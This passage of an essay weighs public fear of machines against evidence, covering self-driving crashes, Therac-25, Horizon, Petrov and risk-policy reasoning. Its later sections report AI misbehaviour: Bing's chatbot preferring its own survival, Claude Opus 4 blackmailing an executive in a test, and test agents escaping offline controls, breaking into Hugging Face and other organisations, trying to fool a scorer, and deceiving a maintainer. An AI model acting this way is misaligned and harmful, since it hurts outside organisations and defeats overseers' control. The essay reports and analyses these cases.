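Cruise then gave people a second reason for distrust. Its staff met officials the next day and tried to play them a video of the crash, but poor internet connections interrupted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors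 stopped funding its robotaxis a few weeks later.

Distrust of Cruise after this was based on evidence. Yet the level of fear in AAA's surveys hardly changed. It had risen sharply in early 2023, before the collision, and it fell two points in the survey a few months after it. People who feared driverless cars in general were not distinguishing Cruise from Waymo, and they were no better informed when they happened to be right about Cruise.

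### Do we forgive people and not machines?

In his 2022 law review article *Robophobia*, Woods argues that people tolerate enormous risks from each other and almost none from machines. Human drivers kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, mostly without national news coverage, while a death involving a self-driving car can make headlines abroad. Woods thinks a machine should be judged by whether it does the job better than whoever does it now. He considers it a bias to reject a better machine because it has flaws, and he regards the people who die as a result as victims of that bias. In Lawfare, he compares this way of talking about robots to refusing to vaccinate.

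His main example is the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, near Phoenix, and the governor of Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Woods notes that the governor announced no new policy in response to the roughly 1,000 people who died in crashes with human drivers on the state's roads that year.

The article has support from people who work on road safety. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes the head of the association of state highway safety offices as saying that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" what human drivers do. By Waymo's figures, every 100 million miles that its cars drive in place of human drivers should prevent about 310 injury crashes, so a city that turned the cars away out of fear should expect more of these crashes.

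But the Uber case is a poor example of bias. Woods compares one death with about a thousand without dividing either by the distance driven. Uber's cars had covered roughly three million miles. If they had been as safe as the average American driver, the chance of a death over that distance would have been about 3%. One death is limited evidence, and it is less striking if other companies' safe miles are included. Still, it was a reason to stop Uber's tests and investigate.

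Woods cites an early police statement that no driver could have avoided the crash, but the police later called it entirely avoidable because the person supposed to be supervising the car had been watching a video. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

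A death caused by a new machine can also deserve more attention than one caused by a human driver because people can learn more from it. People already know roughly how dangerous human drivers are, and one drunk driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers more dangerous. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Being able to correct a whole fleet at once is an advantage over human drivers, but only if someone investigates the first few errors instead of waiting for the average safety record to get worse.

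In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen raise a different objection to relying on averages. They argue that a fleet could reduce deaths overall and still be unacceptable if it shifted harm onto pedestrians or drove in a way that would count as negligence in a person. There is little sign of such a shift in Waymo's figures, since injuries to pedestrians fell even more than injuries in general. But Cruise's car did something that most people would call negligent if a person had done it.

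Woods's other evidence is similarly mixed. He relies on Tesla's claim of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system on, compared with one per 492,000 miles nationally. He admits that a comparison with new cars of similar value would be fairer. Even that would not account for people's tendency to use the system on open highways, where crashes are rarer, with a human ready to take over. He also counts attacks on robots in the street, a nurses' union's campaign against automated care and the movement to ban autonomous weapons as examples of robophobia, while accepting that different concerns probably motivate them. Some of these concerns, such as a nurse's wish not to lose her job to a machine, are not phobias.

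Woods is right that people often compare machines with perfection instead of with the alternative. In one study he cites, the researchers thought self-driving cars would have to be 90% safer than human drivers before people would accept them. If safety is measured by serious injuries, Waymo says its cars already meet that standard, and most people are still uncomfortable with self-driving cars.

### The chatbots that "invented a language"

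In the summer of 2017, newspapers in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system because it had invented a secret language. Some articles suggested that the engineers had panicked.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, a pair of chatbots trained to bargain. The bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each bot, and neither could see the other's values. They first learned to imitate thousands of written negotiations between people, then practised against each other in training that rewarded them only for points.

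The reward didn't require proper English, and when both bots changed at once, their messages became repetitive, with a string of "to me" after a claim about the balls, for example. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one bot's language fixed while the other practised, and the English improved. They had explained this in the paper weeks before the headlines. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings isn't the same as shutting down an AI.

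The story had a strong cue for fear, because two bots seemed to be talking in secret, but almost no hazard, because they controlled only imaginary items such as hats. More worryingly, the paper reported that the bots sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had explicitly taught them to do this. The bluffing got less attention than the garbled English, though it would matter far more in a system that handled real contracts.

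### A radiation machine that nobody suspected

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, built by the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and at least three died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, is still the standard account.

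The machine could treat patients with either a weak beam of electrons or X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. If the target was not in the way, the strong beam could reach the patient. Earlier models had separate electrical and mechanical devices to prevent this. AECL removed many of them from the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, parts of which it reused from the older machines.

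In March 1986, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss part of an edit made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up with a mixture of X-ray and electron settings. It stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to minor faults, so she pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Leveson and Turner put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when a normal treatment was around 200.

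AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that the machine could not give an overdose. The hospital put it back into use, and less than a month later the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked at the keyboard until they could produce the malfunction at will by typing fast enough.

AECL's confidence seemed to rest on expert evidence. Its formal safety analysis in 1983 put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without any apparent justification. The analysis covered worn-out parts but left out errors in the program. AECL was also reassured by the record of its older machines. One of them, the Therac-20, turned out to contain the same fault, but its separate safety devices had blown a fuse instead of letting the beam through, so its years of safe use were evidence that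 those devices worked, not that the program was safe.

A few people had grounds for alarm. The first victim, in Georgia, immediately told the technician that the Therac-25 had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. But the staff saw nothing frightening in the machine, which looked like other hospital equipment and displayed its faults as short messages on a screen, often many times a day.

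### The accounts that were always right

The Post Office's Horizon system was even duller. From 1999 it kept the accounts of thousands of British post offices, most of which sub-postmasters ran as small businesses. Their contracts made them responsible for missing money, so when Horizon showed a shortfall, they had to pay it or face an accusation of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself. Some people went to prison, and many lost their homes or businesses.

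Horizon contained errors that could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. One sub-postmaster who was recording a transfer of £8,000 kept pressing a key because the screen did not seem to respond. The system entered the transfer four times and left her £24,000 short. Staff at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, could also change a branch's accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

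The law made these errors hard to expose. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then abolished that requirement, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could hardly produce that evidence, because it was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office.

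The presumption may be reasonable for a speedometer, but in a large system even a rare fault can produce more innocent suspects than guilty ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 10,000 sub-postmasters are stealing and that a software fault creates a false shortfall for 1% of the honest ones. About 120 sub-postmasters will then have apparent shortfalls, and about 100 of them will be honest. The Post Office helpline told some callers that nobody else was having trouble, so each seemed an isolated case.

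In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had not been reliable, and compared the Post Office's insistence on its reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions. The sub-postmasters had suspected the software for years because they did their accounts on it every week, while the executives, lawyers and judges who trusted it never had to balance a till.

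### Shunning the algorithm and deferring to it

Psychologists have found that people can distrust and overtrust machines in the laboratory too. The best-known experiments on distrust are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In several of them, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Before choosing, some of them saw a series of the model's forecasts and how far off each one was.

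Most participants who had not seen the model at work chose it, but most of those who had seen it chose the human. Seeing the model make mistakes put them off, even though its mistakes were smaller than the person's. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who erred as badly. Woods describes a similar reaction on the roads and draws on this research. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people were much happier to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

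*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. In one experiment, participants estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph and could change their answer after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it and about 30% if they thought people had. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement. Experts in national security gave less weight to the algorithm than laypeople did, which made their answers less accurate.

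The two results are compatible because Logg and her colleagues did not show people the algorithm's mistakes, while Dietvorst and his colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen some. Both tendencies could have harmed the sub-postmasters or the Therac-25's patients. Those systems' errors stayed hidden, so people kept deferring to them, whereas a driverless car makes its errors in the street, where people can see them.

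Qin and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 82,000 participants, found that people tend to prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't seem to need attention to them as individuals. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. This fits the weight-guessing experiment and also medical studies that Woods describes, in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine performed better, presumably because many patients think their own case is unusual.

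In the meta-analysis, people were also more favourable to AI in a physical robot than to an algorithm without a body. This counts against the idea that a body makes a machine frightening, though someone willing to take a robot's advice in a study might still be uncomfortable alone with one at night.

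## Cases in which the feeling was right

A feeling can turn out right and still deserve little credit. Someone who is afraid of all dogs will be afraid of the one that bites. So will someone who noticed it growling, and afterwards both can say they knew. A feeling should pass four tests before anyone counts it as a correct warning:

1. It came before the evidence that confirmed it.
2. It pointed at this machine and not at all machines.
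3. It was right about the kind of harm.
4. It added something to the reasons people already had.

Timing matters because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it. A fear of every machine has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gives no evidence about which machines are dangerous, even when one of them hurts somebody. The kind of harm matters because every technology eventually goes wrong in some way, and a passenger who fears that a driverless taxi will kidnap them is not proved right when it hits a cyclist. A feeling that only repeats the safety report adds no evidence.

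The nurses who sensed infections in newborns before the blood tests came back pass all four. The best-known cases involving machines are less clear.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, checking warnings from satellites that watched American missile fields. A siren sounded. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov's orders were to report an attack to his superiors, but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

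Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, think the satellite registered sunlight as rocket flames. The satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned at that moment, and high clouds above the base probably reflected the light into the sensors.

Petrov gave reasons for doubting the alert, although people tell the story as a victory of instinct over machinery, partly because he later said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." According to RFE/RL, it seemed odd to him that the Americans would attack with just five missiles, he did not entirely trust the newly installed detection system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He told the BBC that the alert, which had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, also seemed suspiciously strong and clear.

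The small number of missiles was the best of these reasons, because his training had led him to expect an all-out attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Five missiles would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. The lack of radar confirmation was much weaker evidence than it sounds. Forden and colleagues say that radar could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30. On those figures, radar would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack, and Petrov decided in less than five.

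Earlier false alarms also supported his judgment. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an exercise tape and worn-out computer chips had caused false American warnings in 1979 and 1980, and the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that such warnings were virtually inevitable. Nobody had ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every earlier warning of one had been false.

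It is unclear whether Petrov acted on gut feeling or training. His judgement does not quite fit Kahneman and Klein's account of skilled intuition, since nobody can practise on real nuclear attacks. But the Sun Journal reports that he had a technical background and had worked on the first Soviet early-warning satellites. He knew that the system had flaws, and his experience was with the machine that failed. He believed that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, military training was not enough by itself, and his civilian education or temperament made the difference, but nobody can test this.

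Petrov was never certain that the alert was false, and later put the odds at 50-50. Even at those odds, staying quiet was the safer choice. Reporting an attack that wasn't happening might well have led his country to start a nuclear war, while staying quiet about a real one would have lost it some minutes of warning, but radars would still have detected the warheads before they landed. Forden and colleagues add that the alert may have gone to the general staff automatically, so it is uncertain how much depended on him.

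Petrov distrusted one new computer system, and he was right about the harm, a false alarm that could have started a war. It is harder to say whether the feeling added anything to his reasons. He did not speak about that night for ten years, so we depend on his memory for which came first. The feeling may have been those same reasons before he could put them into words. Either way, it was not a gut fear of machines. The word "launch" on a large red screen was the frightening thing in the room, and a man acting on fear would probably have telephoned to report an attack.

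### The chatbot that declared its love

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began to let selected users try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days they were posting conversations that alarmed them. The chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and suggested that he apologise. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to be alive, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

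Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the program and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, and it relaxed the limits slightly a few days later. The limits made the strange conversations rarer but did not show what had caused them.

Later research supports the users' alarm more than the idea of a trapped mind called Sydney. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues discussed von Hagen's conversation and argued that such a program has no self to preserve. It plays a character, and its training text contains many stories about machines that want to survive. Like Melanie Mitchell, they warned that role-play can still do real harm if the program can send emails or spend money.

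*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company, where they could read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Still, the study shows that a chatbot can go beyond threatening language and act on a threat when it has access to tools such as email.

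The users' alarm was a response to evidence, since they were reading the chatbot's own messages. Researchers led by Ethan Perez had also reported in December 2022 that larger language models, and those with more of a common kind of training, were more likely to express a wish to avoid being shut down. But the users were alarmed by one particular chatbot. Tens of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, which used similar technology, and few of them had stories like Roose's.

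Roose wrote that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem with chatbots. He worried instead that they would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to commit harmful acts. Several families have since sued chatbot companies, alleging that the chatbots encouraged a relative's suicide. These are allegations, but they concern the danger he described. Nothing comparable supports some users' fear that Sydney was alive and wanted to escape.

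The alarm over Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, added more urgency than information. A user in India had already complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude, with no visible effect. Microsoft changed the product within two days after the Times published Roose's conversation with it.

### AI agents in other people's computers

In the summer of 2026 three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI was the first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised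 access to the systems of three organisations. The *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, describes 122 runs of one exercise. In 10 of them, an agent took unapproved actions on the live internet.

| Whose test | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Entered Hugging Face's systems, took some private data and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Hugging Face, which made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring on 19 July |
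| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations, the first of them in April | Anthropic, when it reread its records in late July |
| AISI | Took 19 unapproved actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project | AISI's security monitoring on 28 July, and a volunteer who refused the code |

The models got onto the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through controls that should have kept them offline. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations the models entered had noticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and had switched off some of the models' safety filters, as was then common in such tests. It found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive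 and severe.

The public feared AI before these events, but not these particular systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the public had no chance to fear it. It was much more like the software agent upstairs at the hotel than the humanoid in the lobby.

Public fear also did not help anyone find the break-ins. The earliest useful signs were in OpenAI's own records. In late May a team there saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It was not running its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have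 alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

One human suspicion does well on the tests. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a software project's volunteer maintainer to accept its code. The volunteer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. They suspected a particular contribution before anybody had told them what it was, and they were right about what it would do. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. People who review code for years see many good and bad contributions, so this was probably closer to the nurses' skill than to gut fear. It may also have been plain reasoning, since AISI does not say what made them suspicious.

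### Right about control, wrong about the reason

Most of the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack seem to have been trying to find out how the test would be marked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. This motive is more mundane than the one in the popular picture, where a machine escapes control because it resents its makers or wants power over them.

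The agents' task was to break into a piece of software in a specified way and bring back a hidden code as proof. For many pieces of software this was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to work out the codes without doing the task. But a paper about the test led them to believe that the scoring program would also check how they had got the code, so hundreds of them tried to learn how to fool the program. Some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

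OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include that check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had, so their attack on a company was unnecessary.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scoring program, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was to understand the scoring for about 60% and to find solutions for about 30%. Early reports got the main motive wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test.

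The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", a term he applies to AISI's cases in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie grants the wish as worded, whatever the consequences. The attack is also better described as instrumental convergence than as malice, because passwords and access to other computers are useful for almost any goal, including a good test score.

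The difference affects what people should do. OpenAI is training its models to say when a task is broken, and to stop. A company that believed its agents hated people would instead look for signs of hatred and find hardly any. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product.

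However, many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and most of those went ahead. A few refused. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did. AISI's agent deceived real people to reach its goal, though AISI can't say when, or whether, it registered that they were real. Anthropic's models wrongly treated the real systems as part of a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

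The evidence about motives has limits too. An agent's written reasoning may not show everything that drives its behaviour. There was far too much of it for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort it and did not have time to check the sorting carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

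People who feared that machines could slip out of human control were right. Those who expected hostility were, on present evidence, wrong about the cause, though the cause may have mattered little to Hugging Face while 700 agents were in its systems.

### What Wiener predicted in 1960

Some people had also predicted the cause. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in 1960. Programs that learned to play draughts had already begun to beat the people who wrote them. Wiener concluded that a machine could go beyond its designer's understanding and might act too fast for anyone to step in, so people had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

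One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win "a nominal victory on points". Sixty-six years later, AI agents attacked a real company to score points in a test.

Wiener described a type of machine that learns, acts faster than its supervisors and pursues a badly specified goal, though he could not have named the model. His description excludes a bedside lamp and the humanoid in the lobby. An engineer who took his warning seriously would check what a test rewards and make sure that someone could stop the machine in time. The same engineer would learn only that people were worried from the public's fear. Wiener did not foresee some things, such as agents that share discoveries and sacrifice their own scores for the group.

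By 2026 some evidence also supported the prediction. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but circled instead, hitting the same targets for points. Since then METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

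It would be unfair to compare the average frightened person with Wiener, a brilliant mathematician whom people remember because he was right. He also made predictions that failed. In 1950 he wrote that automatic factories would cause so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke", but American unemployment stayed far below its 1930s level for the rest of his life. Because he said what would happen and why, readers can see that he was wrong about jobs and right about goals. A general unease about machines is too vague to be proved wrong in this way, so it deserves less credit when something does go wrong.

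### A fear that never stops

A sceptic can object that this gives fear too much credit. People have told stories about rebellious creations since the golem, and anyone who expects disaster every year will eventually be right.

The objection is sound against a fear that really is constant. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of a serious AI accident every year for ten years, another gives 10%, and the accident happens in the tenth year. The first forecaster has the worse record over the decade, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against 0.09 for the second (lower is better). People who praise the first forecaster for predicting the accident usually leave out the nine earlier years, when the forecast was wrong.

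A warning can be repeated unchanged and still be informative. The shuttle's 24 safe flights did not refute the NASA engineers who put the chance of losing one at 1 in 100 per flight. We can judge a warning by whether the level of risk it claims fits the record, and whether it would change if somebody fixed the machine. Wiener gave no probability or date, so nobody can check his warning against the record in the same way. But it would have changed if the machine had, because it applied less to a machine that people could easily interrupt.

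Public fear of AI rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, so people were responding to something real. But this would show that fear follows danger only if fear also rose as machines became more dangerous and focused on the ones that do the harm. In June 2026, Americans were about as concerned as they had been three years earlier, although AI agents had by then entered at least one outside organisation's systems.

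## What part fear should play in making policy

Even if public fear does not rise with the danger, it might still help a government decide what to inspect or forbid. Since the early 1990s, American lawyers and psychologists have argued about what officials should do when voters fear a waste dump more than toxicologists do. Many current positions on AI resemble theirs.

### Choosing what to investigate

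In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court a year later, argued that American regulators spent huge sums on small dangers and neglected larger ones. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean, where one company was still in court over a further $9.3 million to burn the remaining soil. No children played there because the site was a swamp. Children could safely have eaten small amounts of the unburned soil on 70 days a year, and burning it would have raised that to 245 days.

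Breyer blamed a cycle in which the public was frightened by whatever was in the news, Congress passed strict laws, and regulators made cautious assumptions that alarmed the public again. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to compare dangers across the whole government and move money to wherever it would save the most lives.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how such a fear can grow. Suppose a guest films the lobby robot's mouth moving after its voice has stopped, and posts the clip with a warning. The first people to share it are uneasy about what they see. Later ones share it partly because so many others seem worried, and they assume someone has a good reason to be. People who doubt the warning keep quiet because they don't want to be seen defending the robot. Each new post makes the clip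 easier to recall, and people tend to think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall an example. Within a week the hotel faces a campaign, and the clip is still the only evidence.

Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and the activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs." A cascade makes fear look like much better evidence than it is. A poll at the end of that week might find thousands of frightened people, but the government would learn little more from their fear than from the first guest's.

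Kuran and Sunstein, like Breyer, want to insulate civil servants from mass demands for new rules. They also propose a public database where anyone could look up the science on a danger. But they accept that campaigns sometimes do good. For example, the newspaper story about Bing's chatbot got a quick response from Microsoft after a user's complaint had not.

Insulated officials make mistakes too. Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies that showed the same psychological biases as the public, as well as political ones. The Post Office executives who trusted the Horizon accounts were well protected from the sub-postmasters' complaints, which was a large part of the problem. The decisions of an insulated AI office would also depend heavily on whom it hired, because safety researchers and industry engineers disagree widely about catastrophic risk.

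Breyer's criticism applies less to fear that only starts an inquiry. Cleaning up the soil in New Hampshire cost so much because the response went far beyond measuring the danger. A city that reviews its taxis' crash data because residents are afraid might waste a few months of an analyst's time.

A bigger weakness is that inspectors guided by fear alone would never check the hotel's software agent. An inspectorate could deal with this by choosing some systems at random and others by what they have access to, such as payrolls or hospital records. If inspectors also recorded which systems people feared, the random inspections would show how often feared and unfeared systems turn out to be dangerous, and so how useful fear is as evidence.

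### Testing or a ban

Nobody has that measurement yet, but a hypothetical example shows why it could matter. Suppose an AI system might cause a catastrophe costing 10,000 units. The government can require testing, which costs 1 unit and averts 30% of the expected loss, or ban the system, which costs 100 units and averts 90%.

If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, testing saves 3,000*p* units on average and costs 1, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.03%. The ban saves 9,000*p*, which is 6,000*p* more than testing, but it also costs 99 units more, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 99/6,000, or 1.65%. The table shows the cost of each measure plus the loss that would remain.

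| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Mandatory testing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.7 | 100.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 71 | 110 |
| 1.65% | 165 | 116.5 | 116.5 |
| 2% | 200 | 141 | 120 |

Suppose the government's advisers put the probability at 1%, so testing is best, but the public is frightened of the system. The fear justifies a ban only if it is strong enough evidence to raise the probability above 1.65%. That means raising the odds from 1 to 99 to more than about 1 to 59.6, which takes a likelihood ratio above 99 ÷ 59.6, or about 1.66. In the Riga hospital study, the parents' worry had a ratio of 1.4 and the trainee doctors' gut feeling had a ratio of 2.4. The government should therefore stay with testing if fear of machines is as informative as the parents' worry, and ban the system if it is as informative as the trainees' gut feeling. If the advisers' 1% already takes account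 of whatever frightened the public, the fear is not additional evidence and testing is still best.

The answer depends even more on the advisers' estimate. If the government started from 0.38%, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction from AI in 2022, the fear would need a ratio of about 4.4 to justify a ban. If it started from the median specialist's 3%, it should ban the system even if nobody were afraid. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can justify any of these figures. The answer also depends on how much of the loss a ban would avert. If companies abroad kept building the system and the ban averted only 40% of the loss, banning would beat testing only at probabilities above 9.9%, and the fear would need a ratio of about 11.

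The government may be able to order an inquiry before it chooses. Suppose the inquiry gives an alarming result for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems like this one, 100 would be dangerous. The inquiry would give an alarming result for 90 of those and for 990 safe systems. An alarming result would therefore raise the probability of danger to 8.3%, well inside the range for a ban. A reassuring result would lower it to 0.11%, where testing is enough.

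If the government required testing while it waited for the inquiry's result and then acted on that result, its average total would be about 28 units, compared with 71 for testing alone. The inquiry is therefore worthwhile if it adds no more than about 43 units to that total and waiting does no harm. Even if the inquiry added 10 units, waiting for it would be worthwhile unless more than about 60% of the danger fell in the months before the result.

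The inquiry also makes the dispute about fear less important. If it had to decide today, a government that gave the fear a likelihood ratio of 2 would ban the system, at an average total of about 120 units. With the inquiry, its total would be about 44 units plus the price of the inquiry. It would then ban the system only after an alarming result, just as a government that ignored the fear would. The fear would need a ratio of about 15 to justify a ban after a reassuring result.

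### What people will accept

The calculation above treats a catastrophe as a number of units. Paul Slovic, whose surveys found that laypeople dread nuclear power, thinks such numbers leave out much of what people mean by risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he wrote that laypeople sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts usually omit, such as whether people agreed to bear a danger and whether they also get the benefits. A skier and someone living next to a chemical plant may have the same yearly risk of death, but only the skier chose it.

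The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), arguing that emotions help people notice what is morally important about a technology. If a resident is indignant that a company is testing its taxis on her street without asking anyone, she has noticed a lack of consent, which the crash rate does not measure. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead. She wants people to examine them together, and she thinks engineers should pay attention to their own.

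Roeser's argument supports indignation more than gut fear. Indignation is directed at something, and the resident can explain what the company should have done differently. A guest who shudders at the lobby robot may be reacting only to a misplaced eye. If he thinks about it and decides that nobody should make a machine look as though it can suffer, he has a moral objection, but he reached it largely by thinking.

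The law professor Dan Kahan thinks people's fears express their ideas of a good society. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that these ideas affect experts' judgements of risk as well as the public's, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular fears as errors of reasoning. *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) argues that experts know more than the public about how large a risk is, but have no special competence to decide whether the law should favour, say, an egalitarian or a hierarchical society.

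Sunstein disagrees because he thinks many fears rest on simple factual mistakes, which the law should correct rather than follow. His critics Kahan, Slovic and colleagues also offer a defence of him in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They suggest that cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from bitter cultural conflict because it leaves these visions out. A law that openly favours one way of life implies that its opponents' way of life is worse, but losing an argument about crash rates carries no such judgement.

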